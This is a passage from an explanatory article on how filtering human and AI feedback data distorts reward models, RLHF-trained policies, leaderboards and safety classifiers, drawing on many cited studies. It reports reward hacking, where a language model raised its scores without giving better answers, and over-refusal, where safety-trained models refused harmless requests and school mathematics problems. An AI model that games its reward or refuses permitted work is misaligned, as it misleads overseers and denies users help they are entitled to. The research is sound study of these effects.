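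The first model also did badly on new tied pairs. It predicted that one of two nearly equal translations was almost certainly better, and the direction varied from pair to pair. The contrast is probably larger than a typical developer would see, because the clear pairs were the most extreme available and ties made up half of the second dataset.

The second model, trained with the ties included, translated less well, which helps explain why developers discard ties. Chen and colleagues avoided this drop in quality by building Davidson's or Rao and Kupper's formula into the training method. The resulting models performed about as well as the one trained on clear pairs and stayed closer to the starting model.

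### Filters on the prompt

Some filters depend only on the prompt. If the lawyers in the earlier example delete half the medical comparisons without checking which answer won, q_A equals q_B for every pair and the shift is zero. The dataset has fewer medical prompts, but the odds on each remaining pair are right.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) study this situation in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They call a model well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true probability of every outcome. For such models, they prove that ordinary training on the retained data is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Giving extra weight to the surviving medical prompts is unnecessary and can make the estimates less precise. The error still grows if the retained data carries little information about the parameters that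 matter for medical prompts. If the lawyers had deleted every medical comparison, the retained data might carry no information about those parameters.

The result changes when the model is too simple to value caution differently by topic. Suppose half the prompts are medical and half ask for fiction. People prefer the more cautious answer on 80% of the medical prompts and 30% of the fiction prompts. A reward model that gives caution the same value on every topic would learn the average, 55%, and reward caution. If a filter removes three quarters of the medical prompts, the average falls to 40% and the model learns to penalise caution. A model with a separate value for each topic would learn 80% and 30% from either dataset.

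Ge and colleagues show that for models that are too simple, weighting the retained records to match the intended mixture is sometimes the best method. Weighting requires positivity and knowledge of that mixture.

Even a known shift in the verdicts is hard to correct if the model is too simple. Fithian and Hastie give a fictitious example in which oatmeal protects most people from a disease but raises the risk for people with a family history of it. Their model, which assumes oatmeal has the same effect on everyone, estimates that it raises the log-odds of disease by 1.4 when fitted to the whole population. If the analyst keeps equal numbers of sick and healthy people and subtracts the shift, the estimate becomes −0.83, so oatmeal appears protective. The sign changes because the new proportions change which group has the most influence on the fit.

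How much this matters for reward models depends on how flexible they are. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models can represent almost any true pattern, which makes the first result relevant. Fithian and Hastie consider a perfectly specified model unattainable in practice. A large network may be flexible enough to learn a separate preference for each topic, but it must estimate them from data, and with few medical comparisons it may rely on what it learned from other topics.

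### Effects on the trained language model

A reward model's inflated gaps carry over into reinforcement learning. The usual objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the language model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Liu, Ge and Zhu use in their derivation. The probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. The odds between two answers are therefore

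(starting odds of A over B) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Multiplying all rewards by k changes the exponent to k·(r_A − r_B)/β, as does dividing β by k. A developer who trains on unanimous verdicts from three raters therefore gets the policy that unfiltered verdicts would have produced with a third of the intended penalty.

Suppose the starting model writes the cautious and reassuring painkiller answers equally often, 60% of people prefer the cautious one, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives the cautious answer 60% of the time if the developer used unfiltered data and 77% of the time if the developer kept only unanimous verdicts. At β = 0.1, the value in several of the experiments above, the policy exaggerates the preference even without filtering. The odds in favor of the cautious answer are 1.5 to the tenth power, so the reassuring answer appears about once in 59 responses. With the unanimity filter,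 it appears about once in 190,000.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) identifies a related effect that occurs without filtering. With β equal to 1, the objective multiplies the starting model's odds of writing one answer over another by the reward model's odds of preferring it. If the starting model writes A nine times as often as B and 60% of people prefer A, the trained model writes A 93% of the time. The paper calls the extreme case, in which a minority's preferred answer disappears, "preference collapse". Unanimity filtering strengthens the effect, raising A's share to 97% in this example.

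Direct preference optimisation has the same dependence on β, so dropping the reward model does not avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues also point out that when people are evenly divided on a pair, the ideal policy keeps the starting model's odds between the two answers. Tied pairs therefore help keep the policy close to the starting model during training, and discarding them removes that restraint.

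A developer can cancel a uniform inflation by raising β, and may do so without knowing about the filter, by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. This is harder when the developer combines several rewards. If the helpfulness data contains only unanimous verdicts from three raters while the harmlessness data contains single verdicts, the helpfulness gaps are three times too large relative to the harmlessness gaps. Raising β weakens the effect of both rewards but leaves helpfulness with three times its intended relative weight.

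### Errors of strength and errors of order

Multiplying every reward by three exaggerates the strength of preferences but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. A developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best of several answers, a method called best-of-N sampling, would pick the same answers with the inflated rewards as with the correct ones. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the inflation, because larger gaps between rewards move the trained model further from the starting model.

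Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, report results that fit this distinction. They trained one reward model on the share of raters who preferred each answer and another on majority-vote labels, which produced larger gaps. The two performed similarly in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, however, the majority-vote model's use soon led to worse answers, because the language model learned to get high scores without giving better answers.

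The evidence is limited because a separate reward model, which may have its own errors, judged the quality of the answers. Large gaps also may not fully explain the deterioration, because a third model, which estimated a variance as well as a reward for each answer, deteriorated in the same way.

Fang and colleagues also prove that choices alone are not enough to determine the scale of rewards if the amount of noise in people's judgements is unknown. Doubling both the noise and every reward leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Filtering for unanimity therefore has the same effect on the data as hiring more consistent raters, and nobody can tell from the comparisons which the developer did. Their solution requires additional labels that record whether each answer meets a low standard of quality and whether it meets a high one.

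Filtering can also reverse the order of preferences. Suppose 45% of people prefer the cautious answer, and a reviewer keeps 80% of the verdicts for it but only 40% of those for the reassuring one. The cautious answer then wins 62% of the retained verdicts, and a model trained on them ranks the two answers in the wrong order. This happens when the shift in log-odds from filtering opposes the true log-odds and is larger in magnitude, so pairs with nearly even preferences are the most vulnerable. Raising β would slow the language model's move towards the wrong answer but would not reverse it.

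Agreement filters never reverse the preference on a single pair if the raters are independent, but they can reverse the overall preference when a reward model pools pairs it should treat separately. Suppose people judge 850 pairs about medicines, preferring the cautious answer 60% of the time, and 150 pairs about everyday worries, preferring it 10% of the time. From the unfiltered data, a model that gives caution a single value should learn a 52.5% preference for it. If the developer keeps only pairs on which five raters agree unanimously, about 75 of the medical pairs remain, 66 favoring caution and 9 against it. About 89 of the other pairs remain, nearly all against caution. The cautious answer is preferred in only 40% of the retained pairs, because the filter removed most of a large group with a mild preference and kept most of a small group with a strong one.

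### Errors that judges share

Agreement filters, which developers often justify as a way to remove mistakes, remove mistakes that judges make separately but keep the ones they make together. Suppose three AI judges compare 1,000 pairs. All three wrongly choose the longer answer on 200 pairs, and each errs independently 20% of the time on the other 800. A single judge would get about 360 pairs wrong. Requiring unanimity keeps all 200 pairs with the shared error and about 416 of the others, only about 6 of which are mislabelled. The overall error rate falls slightly, from 36% to about 33.5%, but the shared errors in favour of length grow from a fifth of the dataset to almost a third. A reward model can learn these consistent errors much more easily than random ones.

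Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, state the problem in general terms for judges who give numerical scores. They split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is specific to the judge. If the parts are independent, then for J judges

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

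Disagreement here is the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's mean. Its expected value does not depend on the shared error. With four judges, and a variance of 1 for both the shared error and each judge's individual error, the variance of the panel mean's error is 1.25 and the expected disagreement is 0.75. If the variance of the shared error rises to 4, the variance of the panel mean's error rises to 4.25, but the expected disagreement stays at 0.75. Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that comes from their individual errors.

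Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error cannot be detected from the judges' scores. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were a point better. The log-odds formula has the same ambiguity, because a shift and a real preference produce identical data. In an audit of several real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. But they had to measure errors against another reward model, and noise in that model looks like an error that all the judges share, so the true figure may be higher.

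*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves a similar result for choosing among trained models by consensus. The consensus fails only on inputs where at least half of the models make the same mistake, so biases that differ from model to model do little harm. The choice of judges therefore matters, because judges trained on similar data are more likely to share biases.

Developers also apply agreement filters during reinforcement learning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes one for training that reinforces answers scoring above the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If two AI judges strongly disagree about an answer, the filter replaces its score with the group's average, so the answer has no direct effect on the update. But an answer that both judges overrate keeps its high score.

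Other evidence suggests that agreement filters can reduce bias. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues checked existing preference labels against two reward models. They kept a label when it matched both models' preferences and reversed it when it contradicted them. Human reviewers then checked samples and agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the filter reduces systematic bias. The human verdicts are the kind of outside standard that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires, but they could not reveal a bias that the reviewers shared with the reward models, such as a preference for longer answers.

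## Datasets whose filtering can be checked

Anyone with both the unfiltered and filtered versions of a dataset can compare them to measure the filter's effect, but datasets available in both versions are rare. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation*, a study of filters on raters, and found only two that were still available with the work of known bad raters included. They asked other researchers for unfiltered data, but much of it no longer existed. Researchers can also apply a filter to a dataset that is public in full and see what changes.

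### Inconsistent raters

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two public datasets for raters who contradict themselves. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States scored how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100.

Some PRISM raters scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and the researchers found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and formed one on the spot, from whatever stood out, in 14. Only one case looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion. If they are right, a filter that removed these scores would lose very little genuine opinion.

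Filtering PluriHarms by consistency has a larger effect. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores for prompts picked at random. When the researchers split the raters at the median, the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. The correlation between raters' inconsistency and their average score was −0.65. Keeping only consistent raters would therefore make the data stricter.

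The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes them as the shift that filtering causes. If the halves contributed equally, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

The abstract also states that filtering flips the majority label, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this claim, described in an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 dividing harmless from harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half changed the label of 11.

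The paper does not explain how these counts produce 18.6%. They total 28, which would be 18.7% of 150 prompts, so the percentage probably combines both comparisons. The two halves lean in opposite directions, so most of the 28 are probably prompts on which the halves differ. A developer who filtered out inconsistent raters would change only the 17 labels, or about 11% of 150.

It is also unclear whether the stricter labels are better. Prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives a mild question about self-harm a 20 and a dangerous one a 95 gets a higher inconsistency ratio than a rater who gives everything on the theme a 90. The filter may therefore remove some careful raters along with the careless ones. Separate evidence suggests that some of the inconsistency is real. On pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed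 by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on consistency would improve a reward model.

A developer could easily miss the shift towards strictness. Age, income, politics and other recorded traits explained almost none of the variation in raters' consistency. The retained raters could therefore match the original group on all of these traits and still give noticeably higher harm scores.

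### Raters flagged as careless

One of the two datasets Fleisig and colleagues could use is Google's DICES. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a part of it with 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. All 123 raters, who lived in the United States, judged every conversation. The researchers flagged 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They left these raters out of their analysis but kept their ratings in the published data.

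The table compares the raters recruited with those kept.

| Group | Recruited | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 57 | 92% |
| Men | 61 | 47 | 77% |
| Asian | 26 | 21 | 81% |
| Black | 29 | 23 | 79% |
| Latine | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| White | 30 | 25 | 83% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Millennial | 36 | 28 | 78% |
| Generation X and older | 31 | 27 | 87% |

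The filter removed 14 men and 5 women, although it did not use gender. With only 19 removals, chance could explain some of the differences between groups. The change in the mix of raters probably matters little here. Men's share fell from 50% to 45%, so even if men and women differed by 10 percentage points in how often they called a conversation unsafe, the overall rate would change by less than half a point.

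Most projects have less information about their raters and look for bad ones using only their answers. Fleisig and colleagues tested how well this works on DICES and on a survey of 207 workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, 40 of whom had been flagged. They ranked raters by three automatic measures of reliability and removed those with the lowest scores. CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa give higher scores to raters who agree with others, while MACE estimates how often each rater gives the true answer instead of answering without regard to the question. The researchers then compared the remaining raters' average labels with those of the unflagged raters.

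The measures worked best when the researchers removed only 2% to 4% of raters, even though flagged raters made up 15% of the DICES pool and 19% of the survey. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels away from those of the unflagged raters, for every measure. On the survey, no measure ever sorted raters more accurately than keeping everyone, which classifies 81% of raters correctly.

The measures fail because careless raters seldom click at random. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated random raters, all three measures detected them fairly well. But most of the real flagged raters gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. If "no" is the most common answer, a person who always clicks "no" will agree with the others quite often, and a thoughtful dissenter will agree less. Both agreement measures missed simulated raters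 who always gave the most common answer.

The flags are only the judgement of the people who built the datasets. For DICES, one reason for flagging a rater was giving every conversation the same label, so it is not surprising that the flagged raters who were easiest to recognise gave fixed answers. Even so, the experiment shows a risk of undocumented filters. Two developers could both report removing low-quality raters, but if one used response times and the other used agreement, they might have removed very different people.

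### Items on which raters disagree

To study how items were filtered, researchers need each rater's verdict as well as the final label. Zhang and colleagues obtained individual verdicts for MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The public version of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 pairs because its builders had excluded those with high disagreement. With the builders' support, Zhang and colleagues released the individual verdicts, including those on the excluded pairs.

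Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 divided pairs from each dataset, sometimes giving several causes for one pair. They cited length most often, for 38% of the labelled pairs from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2. They cited unclear prompts for 20% and 22%.

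Mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, contributed to only 14% of the pairs on which raters disagreed in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters can overlook such mistakes or weigh them differently, so these disagreements come closest to rater error. A filter that dropped every pair with disagreement would remove about seven pairs for each one involving a mistake in MultiPref, and about four in HelpSteer2. These estimates are rough because the samples were small and the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6).

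Such a filter would also remove particular kinds of comparison. In MultiPref, a fifth of the divided pairs were disagreements over two ways of refusing a request. For example, one answer to a prejudiced question might gently correct its premise while the other apologises and declines. The HelpSteer2 sample contained no such pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how reward models score pairs that divided the raters. They trained models on each dataset and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs. One type of model predicted how helpful people would find each answer on a five-point scale. The table shows the average gap between its scores for the two answers when it was trained on HelpSteer2 labels that combined the raters' verdicts.

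| Raters' verdicts on the pair | Average predicted gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Divided | 1.22 |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Mostly ties | 0.86 |

The model scored one answer clearly higher even when raters disagreed, and the gap was larger on the pairs where they disagreed most sharply. A language model trained with these scores would learn to satisfy one side.

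Training on every separate verdict made the predictions more moderate. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, a Bradley-Terry model gave its preferred answer an average probability of 79% after training on majority labels and 67% after training on all verdicts. The earlier derivations for majority votes imply a change in this direction. But Zhang and colleagues report that even the models trained on all verdicts did not reliably distinguish pairs where raters disagreed from pairs where they agreed. Recovering the discarded verdicts may therefore not be enough if the developer trains a standard reward model on them. Such a model gives each answer a single score, and a small gap between two scores could mean either that people disagree strongly or that nobody has a strong preference.

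### The case for filtering

There is also good evidence that filtering improves reward models. In the largest comparison, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, Liu and colleagues used an early version of the project's dataset with 16 million pairs. They trained one series of reward models on the original data and another on a filtered version. After eight rounds of filtering, the models trained on filtered data averaged 79.0 on public benchmarks, compared with 72.2 for those trained on the original data.

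The filter also identified labels worth reversing. When the researchers swapped the winner and loser in discarded pairs and put the pairs back, the score rose to 83.0. By contrast, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the first model in the series. The pool came from more than 40 public sources, and AI models had written many of its labels, so it probably contained many plain mistakes.

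The results depended heavily on the quality of the filter. In the main procedure, people checked some of the labels, and AI models used those as a guide to the rest. Without that guidance, filtering reached only 74.2 after the same eight rounds. Liu and colleagues also compared filters by asking people to review samples. When two older reward models filtered together, reviewers agreed with 71% of the labels the models kept and 60% of those they reversed. With the two reward models built for the project, one of them trained only on human-verified labels, reviewers agreed with 86% and 92%, as reported earlier. A developer who filters with a weak model may therefore reverse many correct labels.

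High agreement with reviewers does not show that a filter preserved minority opinions. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with one verdict each, and in every pair 90% of people would prefer the same answer. About 900 verdicts will match the majority and 100 will not. A new reviewer will agree with the recorded verdict 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If a filter reverses the 100 minority verdicts, every recorded verdict matches the majority, agreement rises to 90%, and reviewers endorse 90% of the reversals. These figures are close to the ones for Skywork-Reward-V2, but in this example none of the reversed verdicts was a mistake.

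The 92% agreement limits how much dissent the reversals could have erased, at least among people like the reviewers, because on average only 8% of them sided with the original label. But some of the pairs could still be contested. Average agreement would also be 92% if all reviewers thought four fifths of the reversed labels had been mistakes and split 60 to 40 in favour of reversal on the remaining fifth.

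Early in the project, Liu and colleagues used an AI model to label pairs by how controversial they were. They could have reported the reviewers' agreement separately for controversial pairs to show whether the filter was less reliable there, but they reported only overall figures.

RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks they used, has a "Ties" category that may come closer to testing close calls. Their main 8-billion-parameter model had the highest overall score, but it scored 81.2 on Ties, while the best rival they listed scored 90.6. This was its largest deficit in any category, though their previous model of the same size scored only 74.1. The results show that close calls remained a relative weakness, but not that the new filter did any harm.

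Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for removing pairs in which neither reply is clearly better. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's published comparisons and calculated the gap between its scores for the two replies in each pair. They then kept the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a new reward model on those, and used it to train a language model. GPT-4 compared the language model's answers with the replies Anthropic's raters had preferred.

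The table shows how often the language model's answer won. For both kinds of subset, the researchers tried several sizes and reported the one that worked best.

| Language model | All data | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% (40% of data) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% (60% of data) |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% (50% of data) |

With 512 test cases, chance could explain much of the 5-point gain for the smallest model but is unlikely to explain the gains of about 10 points for the other two. Results generally got worse when the researchers kept less than about half of the data. They suspect the reward model then learned an oversimplified version of people's preferences.

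Their mathematical argument for the filter is weaker than these results. Let p be the share of people who would prefer a pair's recorded winner. Training treats the winner as if everyone preferred it. Lin and colleagues calculate that the resulting error is proportional to

Var(p) + (1 − average p)²

If p is 0.9 for half of the pairs and 0.6 for the other half, this comes to 0.0225 + 0.0625 = 0.085. Dropping the close pairs reduces it to 0.01. The calculation measures the error against the ideal result for the pairs that remain, so the filter lowers the error partly by making the task easier. The lower figure doesn't measure how well the model will do on the close pairs that were removed. The derivation also assumes that the recorded winner is always the majority's choice. A single rater often sides with the minority on a close pair, and over many such pairs the errors in the two directions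 tend to balance.

The study's tests could not show much about close calls either. The reward models trained on large-gap pairs were about as accurate as the others at picking the winner in new pairs, and only gave the winners higher probabilities. The new pairs also came from Anthropic's dataset, which lacks ties and the weakest preferences. GPT-4's verdicts measure whether one judge likes an answer, so they would not show that a model had stopped writing the kind of answer that 30% of people prefer.

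A better test would compare a reward model's predicted probabilities with the actual split of votes, on both the pairs the filter removed and the pairs it kept. Until someone runs that test, the two studies support the narrower conclusion that filtering can make a model much better at giving answers most people like, but may make it worse at predicting how many people would disagree.

### Publishing only the best result

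Filtering can also happen after people's votes have been turned into a score. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks the models using a version of the Bradley-Terry model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

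Each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked, so a company that publishes the highest of several scores will tend to publish a lucky one, even if every vote was honest. The unpublished scores are missing not at random (MNAR), because the company withheld them for being low.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site with models from Cohere, which employs several of them and competes in the rankings. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

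The scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If these are 95% margins, the scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Publishing only the best score would then add about 6 points on average with two identical copies, 17 with ten and 22 with 27. Larger gains are possible only if the versions really differ, and then the published score is likely to reflect higher quality as well as luck. The paper's own simulations give widely different gains, about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 from testing 20 in another.

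Someone who knew the number of private versions could correct for part of this effect. Because the company simply keeps the highest score, the number of versions and the margin of error are enough to estimate how much luck contributed. For most filters on feedback data, knowing the number of missing records helps much less.

### Using one dataset's filter to judge another's

With the filtered and unfiltered versions of a dataset, an analyst can count how often the filter kept each kind of record and each verdict. Those counts give the retention probabilities, and the formula in the previous section gives the shift in the log-odds. The analyst can also check whether the shift varies by topic. None of this requires knowing why the filter removed a record.

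These numbers may not apply to a dataset whose discards are lost, because the same rule can have different effects on different data. Dropping pairs that divided annotators would remove 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, and only the sample from MultiPref included disputes over how to refuse. In DICES, MACE found every simulated rater who always gave the most common answer, but on the Mechanical Turk survey, using it to remove raters did worse than removing nobody. Someone who sees only the retained data would not know which of these cases it resembles, and often would not know the rule either.

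Measured filters can still suggest what is plausible in other datasets. In DICES, female raters were about 1.2 times as likely as male raters to be kept, so a gap of that size between groups of raters would be unsurprising elsewhere. But the datasets that allow such measurements are not typical, because they come from people who saved their discarded data and were willing to publish it. These people may also have filtered more carefully than those who kept no record.

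## How filtering changes learned safety limits

A reward model that exaggerates preferences can still rank answers correctly, but a small shift near a safety classifier's threshold changes which messages it allows.

A classifier with a single input is enough to show the main effects. Suppose one number, x, describes how harmful a message is, and the share of raters who would mark it unsafe is

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−2x)

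The 2 is the slope, which sets how quickly the share of raters who call a message unsafe grows as x rises. That share is 50% at x = 0, 73% at x = 0.5, and 88% at x = 1. A developer who wants to block whatever most raters consider unsafe should therefore block every message with x above 0.

### Losing one label more often than the other

Suppose a filter keeps unsafe items half as often as safe ones, whatever their score. As with reward models, this adds the logarithm of the retention ratio to the log-odds, here ln(0.5) = −0.693. A classifier fitted to the retained data therefore learns log-odds of 2x − 0.693 instead of 2x. Its 50% boundary moves from x = 0 to x = 0.35, so it allows messages that up to two thirds of raters would mark unsafe.

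With a slope of 4, the boundary would move only half as far, but the classifier would still allow messages that up to two-thirds of raters consider unsafe, because that limit depends only on the retention ratio. At the original slope, if the filter instead kept safe items half as often, the boundary would move 0.35 the other way, and the classifier would block messages that only a third of raters consider unsafe. A developer who knew the ratio could cancel the original shift by lowering the threshold from 50% to 33%. Without the ratio, the developer could not detect the shift using a test set that had passed through the same filter.

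Some training recipes unintentionally drop examples with one label more often than others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. To create training examples, they instructed the model to refuse each harmful prompt and used a second model to check that it had. With one attempt per prompt, the method failed on 8,009 prompts (19.88%), which the standard recipe would silently drop.

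If the recipe lost no safe prompts and the harmful losses were spread evenly over x, the boundary in the simple example would move by only 0.11. But the losses were probably uneven, because the dropped prompts are the ones the model failed to refuse even when told to. The training data is therefore sparsest where the model most needs correction. López-Ávila and colleagues cut the failures to 79 by retrying with stronger instructions. They do not claim that the repaired data produced a better model, so the effect of dropping the prompts remains unknown.

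A similar filter can remove harmless prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into unsafe behaviour). The model responds to each prompt four times, and the filter removes the prompt if all four responses are refusals. This keeps 91% of the prompts.

The model refused 17.5% of the time. If every prompt were equally likely to be refused, all four attempts would fail on about one prompt in a thousand. Instead, all four failed on 9% of prompts, and these prompts accounted for roughly half of all refusals. The filter then removed them, so the training data had no examples of how to answer the harmless prompts on which the model was most overcautious.

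### Removing disputed items

A filter that requires three independent raters to agree keeps 25% of the messages at x = 0, 69% at x = 1 and 95% at x = 2. The filter triples the log-odds of the label, so the boundary, where the log-odds are zero, does not move. However, fewer messages remain near it.

Other filters remove every message from the region. Suppose an AI judge is unsure about every message between x = −0.5 and x = 1.5, and the developer drops them all. The developer labels the rest by the majority vote of a large panel, so messages below the gap are all labeled safe and those above it are all labeled unsafe. Any boundary inside the gap fits the data perfectly. Standard training tends to place it midway, at x = 0.5, where 73% of raters would call a message unsafe. Collecting more data through the same filter would not help, because none of it would fall in the gap.

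Keeping the individual verdicts helps if the developer also knows the shape of the curve. The share of unsafe verdicts is 27% at the lower edge of the gap and 95% at the upper edge, and a logistic curve through those points correctly crosses 50% at x = 0. But a curve that stayed near 27% until x = 1 and then rose steeply would fit the retained verdicts equally well, and a neural network can represent either curve. The position of the boundary therefore depends on an assumption about the model's form that the developer cannot test with the retained data.

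Dataset builders may delete examples near the boundary because their labels are often unreliable. *Paved with True Intents* examined prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, that a group of classifiers gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. When people relabelled these prompts, 27.5% of the labels changed: 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower, because the researchers selected only borderline prompts.

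Their results favour relabelling over keeping the old labels. With the same prompts and training procedure, the new labels raised a classifier's average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed harmful messages and false alarms.) They did not test deleting the selected prompts, but doing so would have removed mostly adversarial content. In about 70% of these prompts, the writer had tried to disguise the request or confuse the model. The relabelled dataset also omits some content. The researchers removed 222 of 1,946 annotations, mostly because annotators had flagged the prompt, and one reason for flagging was that the prompt was too ambiguous to judge.

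Developers of guard models (safety classifiers for chatbots) handle contested items in different ways. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) had several language models judge each message and excluded any message without majority agreement. They also removed messages labelled "safe" if the judges contradicted the label with enough confidence, and messages labelled "unsafe" if the judges failed to recognise them as unsafe, regardless of confidence. Contested messages are therefore more likely to be removed if they were labelled unsafe, so the filter may make the learned boundary more permissive as well as thinning out the data around it.

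Ilin and colleagues did not report the effect of this filter on its own. They tested a different filter, which removes examples that a model keeps getting wrong during training. It raised F1 on all four test sets, including from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. But on two sets it slightly lowered a measure of how well the scores separate harmful from harmless messages across all thresholds. The F1 gains on those two sets may have come mainly from a better-placed boundary, although the declines were below 0.01 and could be chance.

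Developers can also keep contested items under a separate label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial" category. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a language model relabel 1.92 million labelled samples. They kept the samples whose two labels matched and had the model label the rest three more times. Experts reviewed the samples on which all three attempts agreed on a new label, and those with split results went into a "borderline" class.

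Borderline items make up 5.51% of the final dataset, but this figure doesn't measure how common disputes were, because the builders set a target of about 5% when they balanced the classes. The borderline class also reflects one model's inconsistency, which may differ from disagreement among people. Only 58.46% of the original samples remained after the voting and expert checks, and the published totals do not show whether safe or unsafe labels were lost more often.

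Neither project trained the same model with and without its contested items, so their test scores cannot show which approach works better. The borderline class at least keeps disputed examples, which later developers can use to check where a classifier's boundary lies.

### Missing harmless examples and over-refusal

A dataset can cover each feature of real messages well and still miss a combination of them. Suppose the safety data contains only harmful requests that use alarming words and harmless requests that use ordinary ones. A model can separate the two perfectly by checking for alarming words. Because the data has no harmless requests with alarming words, training on it doesn't penalize the model for refusing a question about how to kill a computer process.

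A classifier can also become too lenient when its training data has no examples of a particular combination of label and wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on a guard dataset with no harmful responses containing refusal wording learned to treat that wording as safe.

Several recent experiments link missing harmless examples to over-refusal, the refusal of requests that a model should answer. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to refuse harmful requests and then tested them on harmless counterparts. GPT-4o wrote the counterparts by changing the harmful requests as little as possible. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally and securely. Before training, one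 model refused 3.6% of the counterparts. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them and 96% of even the loosest paraphrases.

Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training examples, one of about 22,000 general instructions and the other of 248 counterparts to the harmful training requests. The table shows the results for the same model.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 counterparts |
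|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| School mathematics problems, refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful requests, not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A small number of examples close to the boundary worked far better than a large number of ordinary ones, though over-refusal remained well above its original level. The comparison may overstate the counterparts' advantage, because a model that refuses nearly every mathematics problem has learned very little from 22,000 general instructions, and a better-tuned training recipe might have narrowed the gap. A second model showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, refusing 30% of the mathematics problems with general examples and none with counterparts. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miscount answers that are only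 partly refusals.

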